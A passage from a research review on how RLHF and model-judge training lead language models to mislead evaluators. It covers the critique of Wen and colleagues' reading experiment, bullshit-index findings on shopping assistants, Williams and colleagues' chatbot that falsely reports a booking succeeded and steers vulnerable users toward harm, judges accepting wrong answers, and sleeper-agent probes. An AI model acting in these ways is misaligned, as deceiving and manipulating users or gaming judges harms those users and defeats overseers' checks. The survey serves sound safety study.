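The most serious challenge to the experiment came from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog track article. When they reran the original code, they got the same pattern, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But each trained policy chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

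When Chandna and colleagues looked for the cause, they found that neither reward model received the story. Each scored an argument from the question, the two options and the argument itself. A reward model in that position can reward an argument for sounding right, but it has no way to check the argument against the text. (The main text of the original paper does not mention this, though a table in its appendix leaves the passage out of the listed inputs.)

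The policy also lacked information, because the training code cut each story off after about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened versions, and it judged that the shortened one didn't contain enough to settle the question in about 86–88% of the examples. This is a model's judgment, but GPT-4o picked the correct option from the full text more than 90% of the time, so it could evidently handle the material.

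This left little room for improvement. If a policy can work out the answer to 13% of the questions and has to guess between two options on the rest, its expected accuracy is 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5, or about 57%. The wording of some questions may give away the answer, which would raise this ceiling a little. Still, the original finding that accuracy stayed near 50% is weak evidence of what RLHF does to a policy that can read the text.

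Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Their published prompts also label whether each quotation matches the story word for word, which makes invented quotations easy to catch. This time, accuracy rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72%.

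To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the reasoning step but withheld the story from the reward model and shortened the policy's passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement had come from access to the story. However, the reward hacking did not return. This makes the original result look fragile, but it also counts against their statement that the missing text was *entirely* responsible for the hacking. Something about the older model or its prompts seems to have contributed, but they did not run the test that would identify it.

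Chandna and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking only if the reward rose while accuracy fell. The run with the shortened text would not meet that definition, because accuracy stayed near chance while the reward apparently still rose. If human approval had also risen, the approval gap would have grown, which is the outcome at issue here. The study had no human evaluators, so it is unknown whether approval rose.

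The critique has other limits, which Chandna and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They tested only one of the two reading setups. They see no reason the task-specific reward model would avoid the problem, since it also lacked the story, but they did not retrain with it. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and their academic budget didn't cover more. They argue that a policy has to fool the reward model before it can learn to fool people, which is reasonable, but they did not measure the human result directly. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead, but they doubt that the original experiment shows how often ordinary RLHF leads models to do so.

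When Chandna and colleagues raised these points, Wen and colleagues answered that they had limited the information on purpose. They said that human raters often can't read everything, and that the judges in an earlier experiment on the same stories didn't have the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other sources of information.

Realism seems a much stronger defense for cutting the judge's text than for cutting the policy's. Many raters can't check a long document, and a study of misleading answers needs a judge with some weakness like this. But the evaluators in this study could search the passage for three minutes, while the reward model that stood in for them had nothing to search. As for the policy, a developer who wanted correct answers would not normally hide most of the document from the system answering questions about it.

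### What remains of the result

The human measurements still stand, because Chandna and colleagues offer no competing human data. Evaluators read arguments for the same wrong options before and after the policy was trained, and they accepted many more of the arguments after training. The policy's reward came from a model, never from these evaluators. So a policy can learn to persuade people by optimizing against a model that imitates human judgment, which Wen and colleagues had expected to be difficult.

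The control still provides some evidence. Training on correctness raised false positives much less, and it seems likely that the control used the same shortened passages. If it did, the missing text alone did not make the arguments so convincing, and the reward must have mattered.

The experiment can no longer support the claim that RLHF does this under normal conditions, or that an increase of 24 points is typical. In the selection argument, convincing errors spread unless the policy can also produce correct answers and the judge accepts those more often. The original setup largely removed both conditions, because the policy seldom had the information to answer correctly and the reward model had little basis for preferring correct answers. When the story was restored to both models, training mostly improved accuracy. The two results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that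 the information available to each model matters a great deal.

The corrected run's policy was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has tested how convincing those errors are. A policy's mistakes can become harder to catch even as its accuracy improves. The remaining errors could produce an approval gap of up to 28 points, which is less than the original setup allowed but not negligible.

### Misleading without intent

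Wen and colleagues call the behavior they study "unintended", meaning that the *developers* did not set out to produce it. Chandna and colleagues dispute this because they think the setup practically invited misleading answers. Whether the policy itself intends to mislead anyone is a separate question, and the selection argument does not require that it does.

Wen and colleagues did one experiment that bears on this. Researchers at Anthropic had built a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity, and tried it on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appeared. They derived the probe from the difference in the model's activity when it answered yes and no to the question of whether it was a helpful AI. The probe separated flawed programs from sound ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores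 a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is guessing.)

Wen and colleagues replaced this simple probe with a small trained network, searched over many settings and reported the best score. The network worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on their own policy, which was trained with RLHF to write programs.

A probe's success on a model with planted deception doesn't show that it will catch misleading outputs that arise from ordinary training. A sleeper agent has a built-in switch between two kinds of behavior, and the probe may simply be detecting that switch. An ordinary policy trained for approval has no such switch, so the probe should fail if the policy misleads without any internal signal of doing so. But the probe would also fail if a small model couldn't tell which of its programs were wrong, so the failure alone doesn't show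 which explanation is right.

In the reading experiment, deliberate deception is an especially poor explanation because the policy usually lacked the part of the story that contained the answer, so it often had no truth to conceal. Training rewarded it for making a case whether or not it had that part.

Philosophers have a term for speech like this. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, take up Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to say the opposite, while a bullshitter doesn't let it affect what they say. To measure this in a language model, Liang and colleagues compare *p*, the probability the model assigns to a statement when asked about it in a multiple-choice format, with *y*, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it:

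Bullshit Index = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here *r* is the correlation between a model's claims and its beliefs. It is near 1 for an honest model and near −1 for one that systematically lies, so both get an index near 0. The index approaches 1 when a model's claims are nearly uncorrelated with its beliefs.

They applied these ideas to shopping assistants. A customer wants a certain feature, and the assistant has private information that lists the feature as present in the cheapest product, absent from it, or unspecified. The table shows how often an assistant based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 claimed that the product had the feature.

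| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A standard measure of association between the information and the claim (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The model's beliefs, as measured by the multiple-choice questions, did not deteriorate in the same way. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. "Indifferent" is slightly too strong, since the assistant still made the claim more often when it was true. Regardless of the index score, a customer could fairly call it lying when a model asserts a feature in two-thirds of the cases where it has been told the opposite.

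*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier work that produced these assistants. A larger language model played the customer and rated each conversation before learning how the purchase turned out. During training, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell, eventually below the value of buying nothing. Letting the simulated customers learn the outcome before rating removed much of the incentive to exaggerate. In an online study with real participants, assistants trained this way gave people better outcomes and left them more satisfied. But the original assistants learned to exaggerate from a model's feedback, so their false claims are only indirect evidence about human raters.

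### Users who rate their own conversations

Paid evaluators usually judge whether an answer is good for someone else. Companies can also train on users' own reactions, such as a thumbs-up after a chat. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what this might lead to in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. (Carroll also co-wrote the critique above.) They used language models to simulate the users, because repeatedly deploying a potentially harmful chatbot on real people would be costly and ethically difficult.

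The researchers began with a version of Llama 3 that had already had safety training and almost always behaved acceptably in their tests. They collected conversations, trained the model on the positive and negative ratings, and repeated the process. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, the model tried to book a trip for the user, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

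This resembles the hidden error messages in Lang and colleagues' example, and a rater with the same limited view could make the same mistake. Williams and colleagues' result depends more on the feedback coming from users. They made only 2% of the simulated users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. In therapy-like conversations, the policy learned to recognize these users from their background and encouraged destructive behavior in them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Standard tests for toxicity and flattery showed no difference between the trained policy and the original model.

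Williams and colleagues explain that a policy normally has no information about the paid annotator who will score its output. It can exploit weaknesses that are common among annotators but can't pick out the few who have an unusual one. Users, however, reveal a lot about themselves as they talk. Their ratings also reflect how they feel about the conversation, which may have little to do with whether its content was correct.

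The evidence about real users is therefore weaker than the dramatic behavior suggests. The experiment shows that an optimizer can find and exploit a small vulnerable group if that group gives the assumed feedback, but not how many people would respond that way or how strongly.

When Williams and colleagues let the policy write down its thoughts before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. In some cases it wrote openly about manipulating the user for the user's own benefit. Training had not directly rewarded this written reasoning. The reasoning could reflect a real plan or a justification for behavior that training had already made likely, and Williams and colleagues do not think their evidence settles which.

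### Persuading people about politics

Real people did supply the signal in a much larger study of persuasion. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults online between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants talked with one of 19 language models that were trying to change their minds about a political issue. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group.

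In one part of the study, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-*n* sampling, the method Gao and colleagues used to study overoptimization, but here the reward model had learned from changes in real people's opinions.

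Hackenburg and colleagues report that, for open models without extensive training by their developers, the selection increased the persuasive effect by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and reduced the share of claims rated accurate by 2.22 percentage points. Both effects are modest, but the selection was also mild, and nothing in the reward favored false statements. For commercial models, the gain in persuasion averaged only 0.63 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike.

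Instructions had a larger effect on accuracy. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, and it also made some of the most persuasive models less reliable. With this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies. Only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. (A model with web search rated the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.)

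In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, falsehoods did not seem to persuade people better than facts did. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use invented information, its claims became slightly less accurate and it did not become more persuasive. Across the whole study, they found no sign that inaccurate claims helped once they accounted for the total number of claims. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product. Models persuaded people by supplying a lot of apparent evidence, and as they supplied more of it, more of it was wrong.

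The political conversations differ from the reading experiment. The participants were not raters, and nobody asked them to decide whether a statement was correct. Many of the issues had no correct answer, and the models had explicit instructions to persuade. A model could also have made its case with true claims alone, whereas a policy in the reading experiment that had chosen the wrong option could win approval only by making that option convincing.

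Another result from the same study suggests that accuracy and persuasion need not conflict. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained the open models to imitate especially persuasive conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 percentage points and persuasiveness stayed about the same. Both this training and selecting replies for their predicted persuasiveness used data about what had persuaded people, but only the selection made the models' claims less accurate.

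## Wrong answers that model judges approve

Evaluators in the reading experiment had three minutes to check an argument against a long story. A model judge has no such time limit and can easily do grade-school arithmetic, but it can still accept a wrong solution because it looks right. Training a policy on the judge's verdicts can make the judge accept many more wrong solutions.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

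Zhou used Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, as both policy and judge. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school problems, then graded each one without seeing the correct answer. Whenever it accepted one answer to a problem and rejected another, Zhou trained it to make the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Zhou did three runs, each with two rounds of this process.

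Before training, the model approved 72% of its own answers on 1,319 test problems, but only 21% were correct. Two rounds of training raised approval to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. This widened the gap between approval and accuracy by 23 points, though much of it was there from the start. With five rounds, approval held near 90% and accuracy still showed no measurable change. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters behaved similarly, ending with gaps of 53 to 64 points on a smaller test sample.

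The number of wrong answers barely changed, but the judge accepted more of them. The wrong answers it accepted after training were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic. They were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, so padding does not explain the increase.

Zhou deliberately lowered the policy's accuracy to 20% by switching off its usual step-by-step reasoning and having it return only a final answer and a brief trace in a fixed format. When they could reason normally, the Qwen3 models got 76–88% of answers right. Suppressing the reasoning imitates a task at the edge of a policy's ability, where most of its answers are wrong.

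That makes the experiment artificial, because nobody who wanted correct arithmetic would train a model this way. The judge also had little room to work through the problems. It was instructed to solve each one independently, but its instructions capped the reply at 256 tokens and listed the score before the explanation. The same model solved 93% of the problems on its own, and it accepted very few wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a judge reads a solution without working the problem, even if it could have found the mistake.

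As a control, Zhou repeated the training with a reward for matching the answer key. The approval gap moved by less than one percentage point, and accuracy rose by about three points. In the matching run, which used the judge's verdicts as the reward, approval rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat. Rewarding the judge's approval therefore caused the inflation.

### Errors that other judges also accept

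The policy might simply have found a quirk of Qwen3-4B. To test this, Zhou gave its answers to judges that had played no part in the training. The table shows one of the three runs. (The last column follows from the reported difference between the two acceptance rates.)

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Correct answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% |
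| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B (Google) | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama unanimous | 43.8% → 55.2% | 74.9% → 63.8% |

After training, every judge accepted more wrong answers, including the judges that had no influence on the training. The increase was smallest for Llama. Llama also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but more than half of that decline came from rejecting more correct answers.

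Requiring unanimity is the strictest way to combine judges, yet the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers, barely fewer than the 57% that Llama accepted alone. The panel also rejected more than a third of the correct answers. Its 55% acceptance rate for wrong answers was the lowest of three runs, which averaged 65%.

Using the unanimous verdict of the three-judge panel as the training reward made the problem worse. On a smaller test sample, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. A Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel also accepted more wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%.

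Errors that fool one judge do not always carry over this well to another. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained smaller policies on similar problems against separate judges that stayed fixed. Errors that fooled a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge rarely fooled a small Llama judge, but errors that fooled larger Qwen judges sometimes did.

### Why a panel shares its members' mistakes

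Zhou's explanation is that a judge without the correct answer scores how plausible a solution looks, and that judges from different companies largely agree on what looks plausible. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 50%. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time (0.5³). But all three accept 73% of the plausible wrong answers (0.9³) and almost none of the rest, so the panel's false-positive rate is about 36%. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, that rate rises to 73%.

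Zhou proves a general version. Let *s* be how plausible a wrong answer looks and *q*(*s*) a judge's chance of accepting it, which never falls as *s* rises. If the judges' verdicts are independent once *s* is fixed, then

average of q₁(s)q₂(s)q₃(s) ≥ average of q₁(s) × average of q₂(s) × average of q₃(s)

The left side is the unanimous panel's false-positive rate, and the right side is the rate for fully independent judges. Under majority voting, or any other rule where an extra acceptance never counts against an answer, making errors more plausible cannot lower the panel's false-positive rate.

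Zhou's measurements fit this account, but they also show that shared mistakes are only part of the problem. Before training, independent judges with the same individual error rates would have unanimously accepted about 24% of wrong answers, while the panel accepted 44%. After training, the figures were 47% and 55%, because each judge was accepting so many errors that even independence would not have helped much. So the judges already shared many mistakes, and training then raised all their error rates together, as one would expect if they respond to the same signal.

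Shared mistakes also appear when nobody has trained a policy against the judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges pick the better of two responses and estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For ten judges based on open models, ρ was 0.21, so the panel gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger judges, from the GPT, Claude and Grok families, were correct about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and together gave about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They were still the better panel, since their majority vote was correct on 93% of the pairs, but their agreement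 was only slightly stronger evidence than one judge's verdict.

Judges accept some wrong answers because they are plausible. A judge also tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. This inflates the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company as the judge. This tendency probably explains little of Zhou's result, because the judge there could solve nearly all the problems on its own.

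Judges on a panel can also wrongly reject the same correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". When one of four judges from different companies rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it as well. Their strict judges doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and the trained models stopped answering most such questions even though they still knew the answers. Models trained against a majority vote of five judges stopped answering them too.

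### When the failure is severe

Zhou's largest gaps came from policies that were usually wrong, with a judge that was usually lenient. Without either condition, the effect was much smaller:

- With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-4B was right about 84% of the time on a harder variant of the problems, and the final gap was about 9 points. The judge was still a poor detector of errors, accepting 54% of them, but there were far fewer errors to accept.
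- On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model started at 89% correct. Approval ended up about 4 points *below* accuracy.
- When Llama-3.1-8B judged its own answers, it began by accepting only 13% of the wrong ones. Approval still pulled away from accuracy, but less than it did with Qwen.

Zhou combines the two conditions into a risk score by multiplying the judge's starting false-positive rate by the share of answers that are wrong. The result is the share of all outputs before training that are wrong but that the judge accepts. For the main experiment, it is about 0.65 × 0.79, or 51%. The score correctly ranked Zhou's settings by how severe the failure became.

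A high starting score does not always lead to failure. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, and the starting score was about 41%. In three of five runs, approval rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, approval did not rise. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so a developer who ran the experiment once could easily have concluded that the judge was safe.

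Wang's policies wrote ordinary worked solutions, so the failure can occur even when a policy shows its reasoning. Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge. Judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded acceptance, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points and often fell. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly calculated that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but the judge accepted its solution even though it gave the total for all three as 31 instead of 41.

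The quality of the judge made a large difference. A policy with half a billion parameters started with 33% accuracy. After training against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, its accuracy was unchanged and the judge's approval had risen from 47% to 58%. Training against a 1-billion-parameter judge raised approval from 62% to 100% and cut accuracy to 2%. (Google DeepMind's debate study likewise found that a weaker judge sped up reward hacking.)

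Training the same small policy on the answer key left it at about 32%, so the judge can explain the collapse but not the lack of improvement. A larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained about 5 points from the answer key but showed no clear gain under any judge. Both policies are tiny by current standards, and Wang trained most of these combinations only two to four times.

The kind of task may also matter. In Yue and Vance's trivia experiments, judges also rewarded wrong answers, but the policies mostly memorized a particular wrong answer for each question. A judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on the training questions, but only 3 points more often on new questions. Unlike a false fact about one city, a convincing way of laying out arithmetic can help a policy on other questions, which may be why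 Zhou and Wang saw the problem on new ones. Yue and Vance also penalized their policies for moving far from the original model, which limited how much training could change them.

### Judges that reason before they grade

For requests with no answer key, Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. It scored responses to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They then fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these scores to act as judges. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores, and reasoned in writing before scoring.

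Liu and colleagues then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on the small judges' scores. With the judges that scored immediately, most policies eventually earned the maximum score from the judge used to train them, while their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then fell. This happened with judges of every size. Larger judges only raised the peak and delayed the decline. Penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point didn't prevent the decline either.

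Policies trained on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges that reasoned first kept improving according to the gold judge too, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. These judges seemed to solve the problem, but all of the roughly 100 outputs the researchers read from one high-scoring policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, were self-justifying refusals of the kind described earlier. The gold judge still gave high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times, including warnings about this behavior.

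The outputs also won approval from a judge outside the experiment. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which a model judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's responses with those of a baseline. On creative writing, the 8-billion-parameter policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above much larger models such as Gemini 2.5. On difficult technical requests, it won only 39% of the time against a different baseline. A second policy, trained on a judge that compared pairs of responses, used similar tricks and scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on technical requests.

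This failure is more extreme than Zhou's, because the judges approved outputs that a human reader would reject at a glance. It is less clear how widely the trick would transfer, because GPT-4.1 and the gold judge both come from OpenAI, and the policies based on the two Qwen models did worse on the benchmark.

### Why agreement on fixed examples was a poor guide

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each small judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 existing responses, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

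| Small judge | Agreement before training | Result according to the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, immediate score, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Very high scores |
| 8B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Very high scores |

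Training against the judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while training against one of the judges with the lowest agreement led to policies that the gold judge rated highly. A high rating did not mean the policy had done the task. Agreement therefore predicted neither the gold judge's ratings after training nor the quality of the outputs.

This is probably because the 738 responses came from models that had not been trained against these judges. A test of that size will probably miss a kind of text that the judge misgrades if it makes up only one response in 10,000, and even if one such response is in the sample, it will barely change the overall figure. But if the policy produces that text even occasionally, training can make it the usual output, and the judge's accuracy on other text then matters little.

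Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a similar mismatch in mathematics, with judges that could see the correct answer. They checked answers with rules first, then used a small model to recheck those the rules rejected. With an off-the-shelf model as the second check, the trained policy averaged 57.3% on several mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% using the rules alone. Fine-tuning the small model made it more accurate on fixed examples, raising the share of correct answers it recognized from 49% to 62%. But the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned model, and its best average was only 55.6%.

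Huang and colleagues found that judges that gave a verdict directly were harder to exploit than those that wrote out their reasoning first. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning judges had seemed better until someone read the outputs. Reasoning before a verdict evidently does not prevent exploitation by itself.

Lyu and colleagues found the same mismatch in the judges they tested. A judge's accuracy on fixed examples predicted which runs would end in exploitation worse than guessing would (AUROC 0.379), although this comparison covered only four judges.

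For judges without special fine-tuning, tests before training may be more useful. In Wang's experiments, judges that better separated the starting policy's right answers from its wrong ones generally ended up less deeply fooled, though the relationship was loose (a rank correlation of −0.69). Three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had starting AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.89 on the same policy's answers, but late in training the Qwen judge accepted 47% of wrong answers, the Llama judge 76% and the OLMo judge 89%.

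### An accidental case

In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) describes discovering reward hacking by accident while comparing rewards for a different project. Su trained four models on four mixtures of tasks, with GPT-4o grading answers to factual questions. In one of the 16 runs, a Qwen3-4B policy's scores suddenly jumped after about 400 steps, even on questions not used in training.

On a fixed sample of 150 of those questions, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the policy's responses correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. The untrained model's figures were 5.3% and 8.0%, so training had changed how the policy presented its answers without making it more knowledgeable. GPT-4o had the reference answer each time it graded, yet it made this mistake consistently, giving 95–97% of the responses the same grade in all five repeated gradings.

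The other 15 runs showed nothing similar. Su then replaced the judge's long instructions with a short request to compare the two answers, and has not seen the behavior again in many later runs. But Su does not report rerunning the original setup, so the new instructions may have fixed the weakness, or the one policy may have found it by chance.

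## Code and arguments that are harder to check

Su confirmed the inflated grades by searching each response for the reference answer. A judge with no reference has to find the mistake in the output itself. How hard that is depends partly on how the policy writes, and training can make mistakes easier or harder to find without changing accuracy.

Take a program that should report whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that years ending in 00 count only if they are divisible by 400.

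| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Three short lines, one for each part of the rule | A dense formula full of unexplained numbers that works for every year |
| Wrong | A line that accepts every even year | A dense formula full of unexplained numbers that works from 1901 to 2099 but fails for 2100 |

Both dense formulas give the right results for 2024, 2025 and 2026, and reading the code doesn't help much.

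If training makes wrong programs harder to check, approval can rise even though the number of errors stays the same. Suppose a policy writes 100 programs, of which 40 are correct. Evaluators accept all the correct programs, reject every wrong one that is easy to check, and miss the errors in half of those that are hard to check. If 20 of the 60 wrong programs are hard to check, evaluators accept 10 of them and approval is 50%. If training raises the number of hard-to-check programs to 50, evaluators accept 25 of them and approval is 65%. Accuracy is 40% in both cases, but the false-positive rate rises from 17% to 42%.

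Real evaluators also reject some correct programs because the code is too hard for them to follow. Training on approval therefore tends to favor correct outputs that are clear and wrong outputs that are obscure. How strong this effect is depends on what the judge does when unsure. If the judge rejects whatever it cannot follow, obscurity no longer helps wrong outputs get approved.

### Programs that pass the tests people write

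In the reading experiment, evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. Wen and colleagues also ran a programming experiment. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, an open model for writing code, on 2,148 reference solutions to programming problems, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems.

Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they designed a reward that imitated how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly ran small tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complex inputs such as very large numbers. The reward was 1 for any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 for the rest. A test counted as simple if many of the untrained policy's programs passed it. This reward matched the evaluators' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost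 as well as one evaluator's verdicts matched another's (0.63). Passing the full set of tests correlated less well with the evaluators' verdicts (0.49).

The evaluators were ten computer science or electronic engineering students who had experience with Python. Wen and colleagues had started with twenty and dropped those whose verdicts seemed to come from a chatbot or who wrote careless tests. Each evaluator had ten minutes per program.

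After training, approval rose by 14.3 points while accuracy barely increased. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and their false-positive rate from 29.6% to 47.9%. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors on the trained policy's programs, though with so few people the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). They spent slightly longer on these programs, an average of 558 seconds rather than 540, and wrote slightly more tests. They were less sure of their mistakes than the readers had been. When they accepted a wrong program, they mostly reported 75% confidence rather than 100%.

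As before, the false-positive rate covers only problems that the policy got wrong both times. The comparison is less clean than in the reading experiment because the whole program could differ, not just the argument. Training on two simple tests may have turned hopeless programs into ones that work on simple inputs but still count as wrong because they fail at least one of the full tests. Such programs are harder to catch partly because they are closer to correct.

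That cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the convincing programs were further from being right. In the paper's main example, a list contains only the numbers 1 and −1, and each query gives a range of positions in it. The program must determine whether rearranging the list can make the numbers in that range sum to zero. This is possible if the range has an even length and the list has enough of each number to fill half of the range.

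The untrained policy's program makes this decision in a short function called "check", which uses only the numbers at the two ends of the stretch. Those two numbers don't determine the sum of a longer stretch, and evaluators could easily see the mistake. The trained policy's program has no such function. It sorts the queries, keeps a running total and answers queries inside nested loops, but it ignores the rearrangement that the problem allows. Evaluators struggled to follow the code and relied on their own tests, all of which the program passed. However, it passed only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained policy's program.

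More generally, the trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions (named pieces of code that each do one job) and higher cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through the code. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first. In a problem about giving change to people in a cinema queue, the untrained policy's program could look for a customer before the start of the queue, and an evaluator noticed. The trained policy's program avoided this mistake but was also wrong. Its evaluator accepted it after it passed all five tests the evaluator had written.

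Chandna and colleagues, who showed that the reading experiment had cut off the stories, found a milder version of the problem here. The training code cut problem statements off after 384 tokens, which removed the end of roughly 30% of them. It also limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens, although some reference solutions are longer. A program that is cut off fails its tests, so the limit may itself have rewarded dense code with fewer helper functions. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the policy without these limits, but they said they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect.

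A control run gives some reason to agree with them. Wen and colleagues also trained a policy to pass the full set of tests. Accuracy rose, the false-positive rate increased much less, and evaluators' confidence became a better guide to which programs were correct. This run probably had the same length limits, and if so, the limits alone cannot explain the result.

The training reward came from a weak test that stood in for a human, and no person or reward model scored the programs. This makes the experiment a borderline case between misleading a judge and exploiting a test that wrong programs can pass. Still, the trained policy's wrong programs could pass three to five tests that evaluators made up afterwards, so the policy had learned something that carried over to checks by real people.

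### Correct answers that people cannot follow

Training can make outputs harder to check even when no judge is involved. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. As training continued, the model wrote longer solutions and worked through each question in several ways. The solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, though they still reached the right answer.

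The researchers then gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgments across several versions of the model. People judged the trained model's solutions more slowly and less accurately than the untrained model's. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the trained model's solutions. The decline was greatest on questions the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

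To counter this, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a strong model, the prover, and a verifier with about a thousandth of its computing power. In each round, they first train the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, then train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, the prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that do. The next verifier trains on the output of both roles, so a trick that worked in one round tends to fail in the next.

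The game aims for a strict form of checkability with two conditions. *Completeness* means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. Soundness covers the most convincing wrong answers a policy could be trained to give, while an ordinary false-positive rate covers only those it happens to give.

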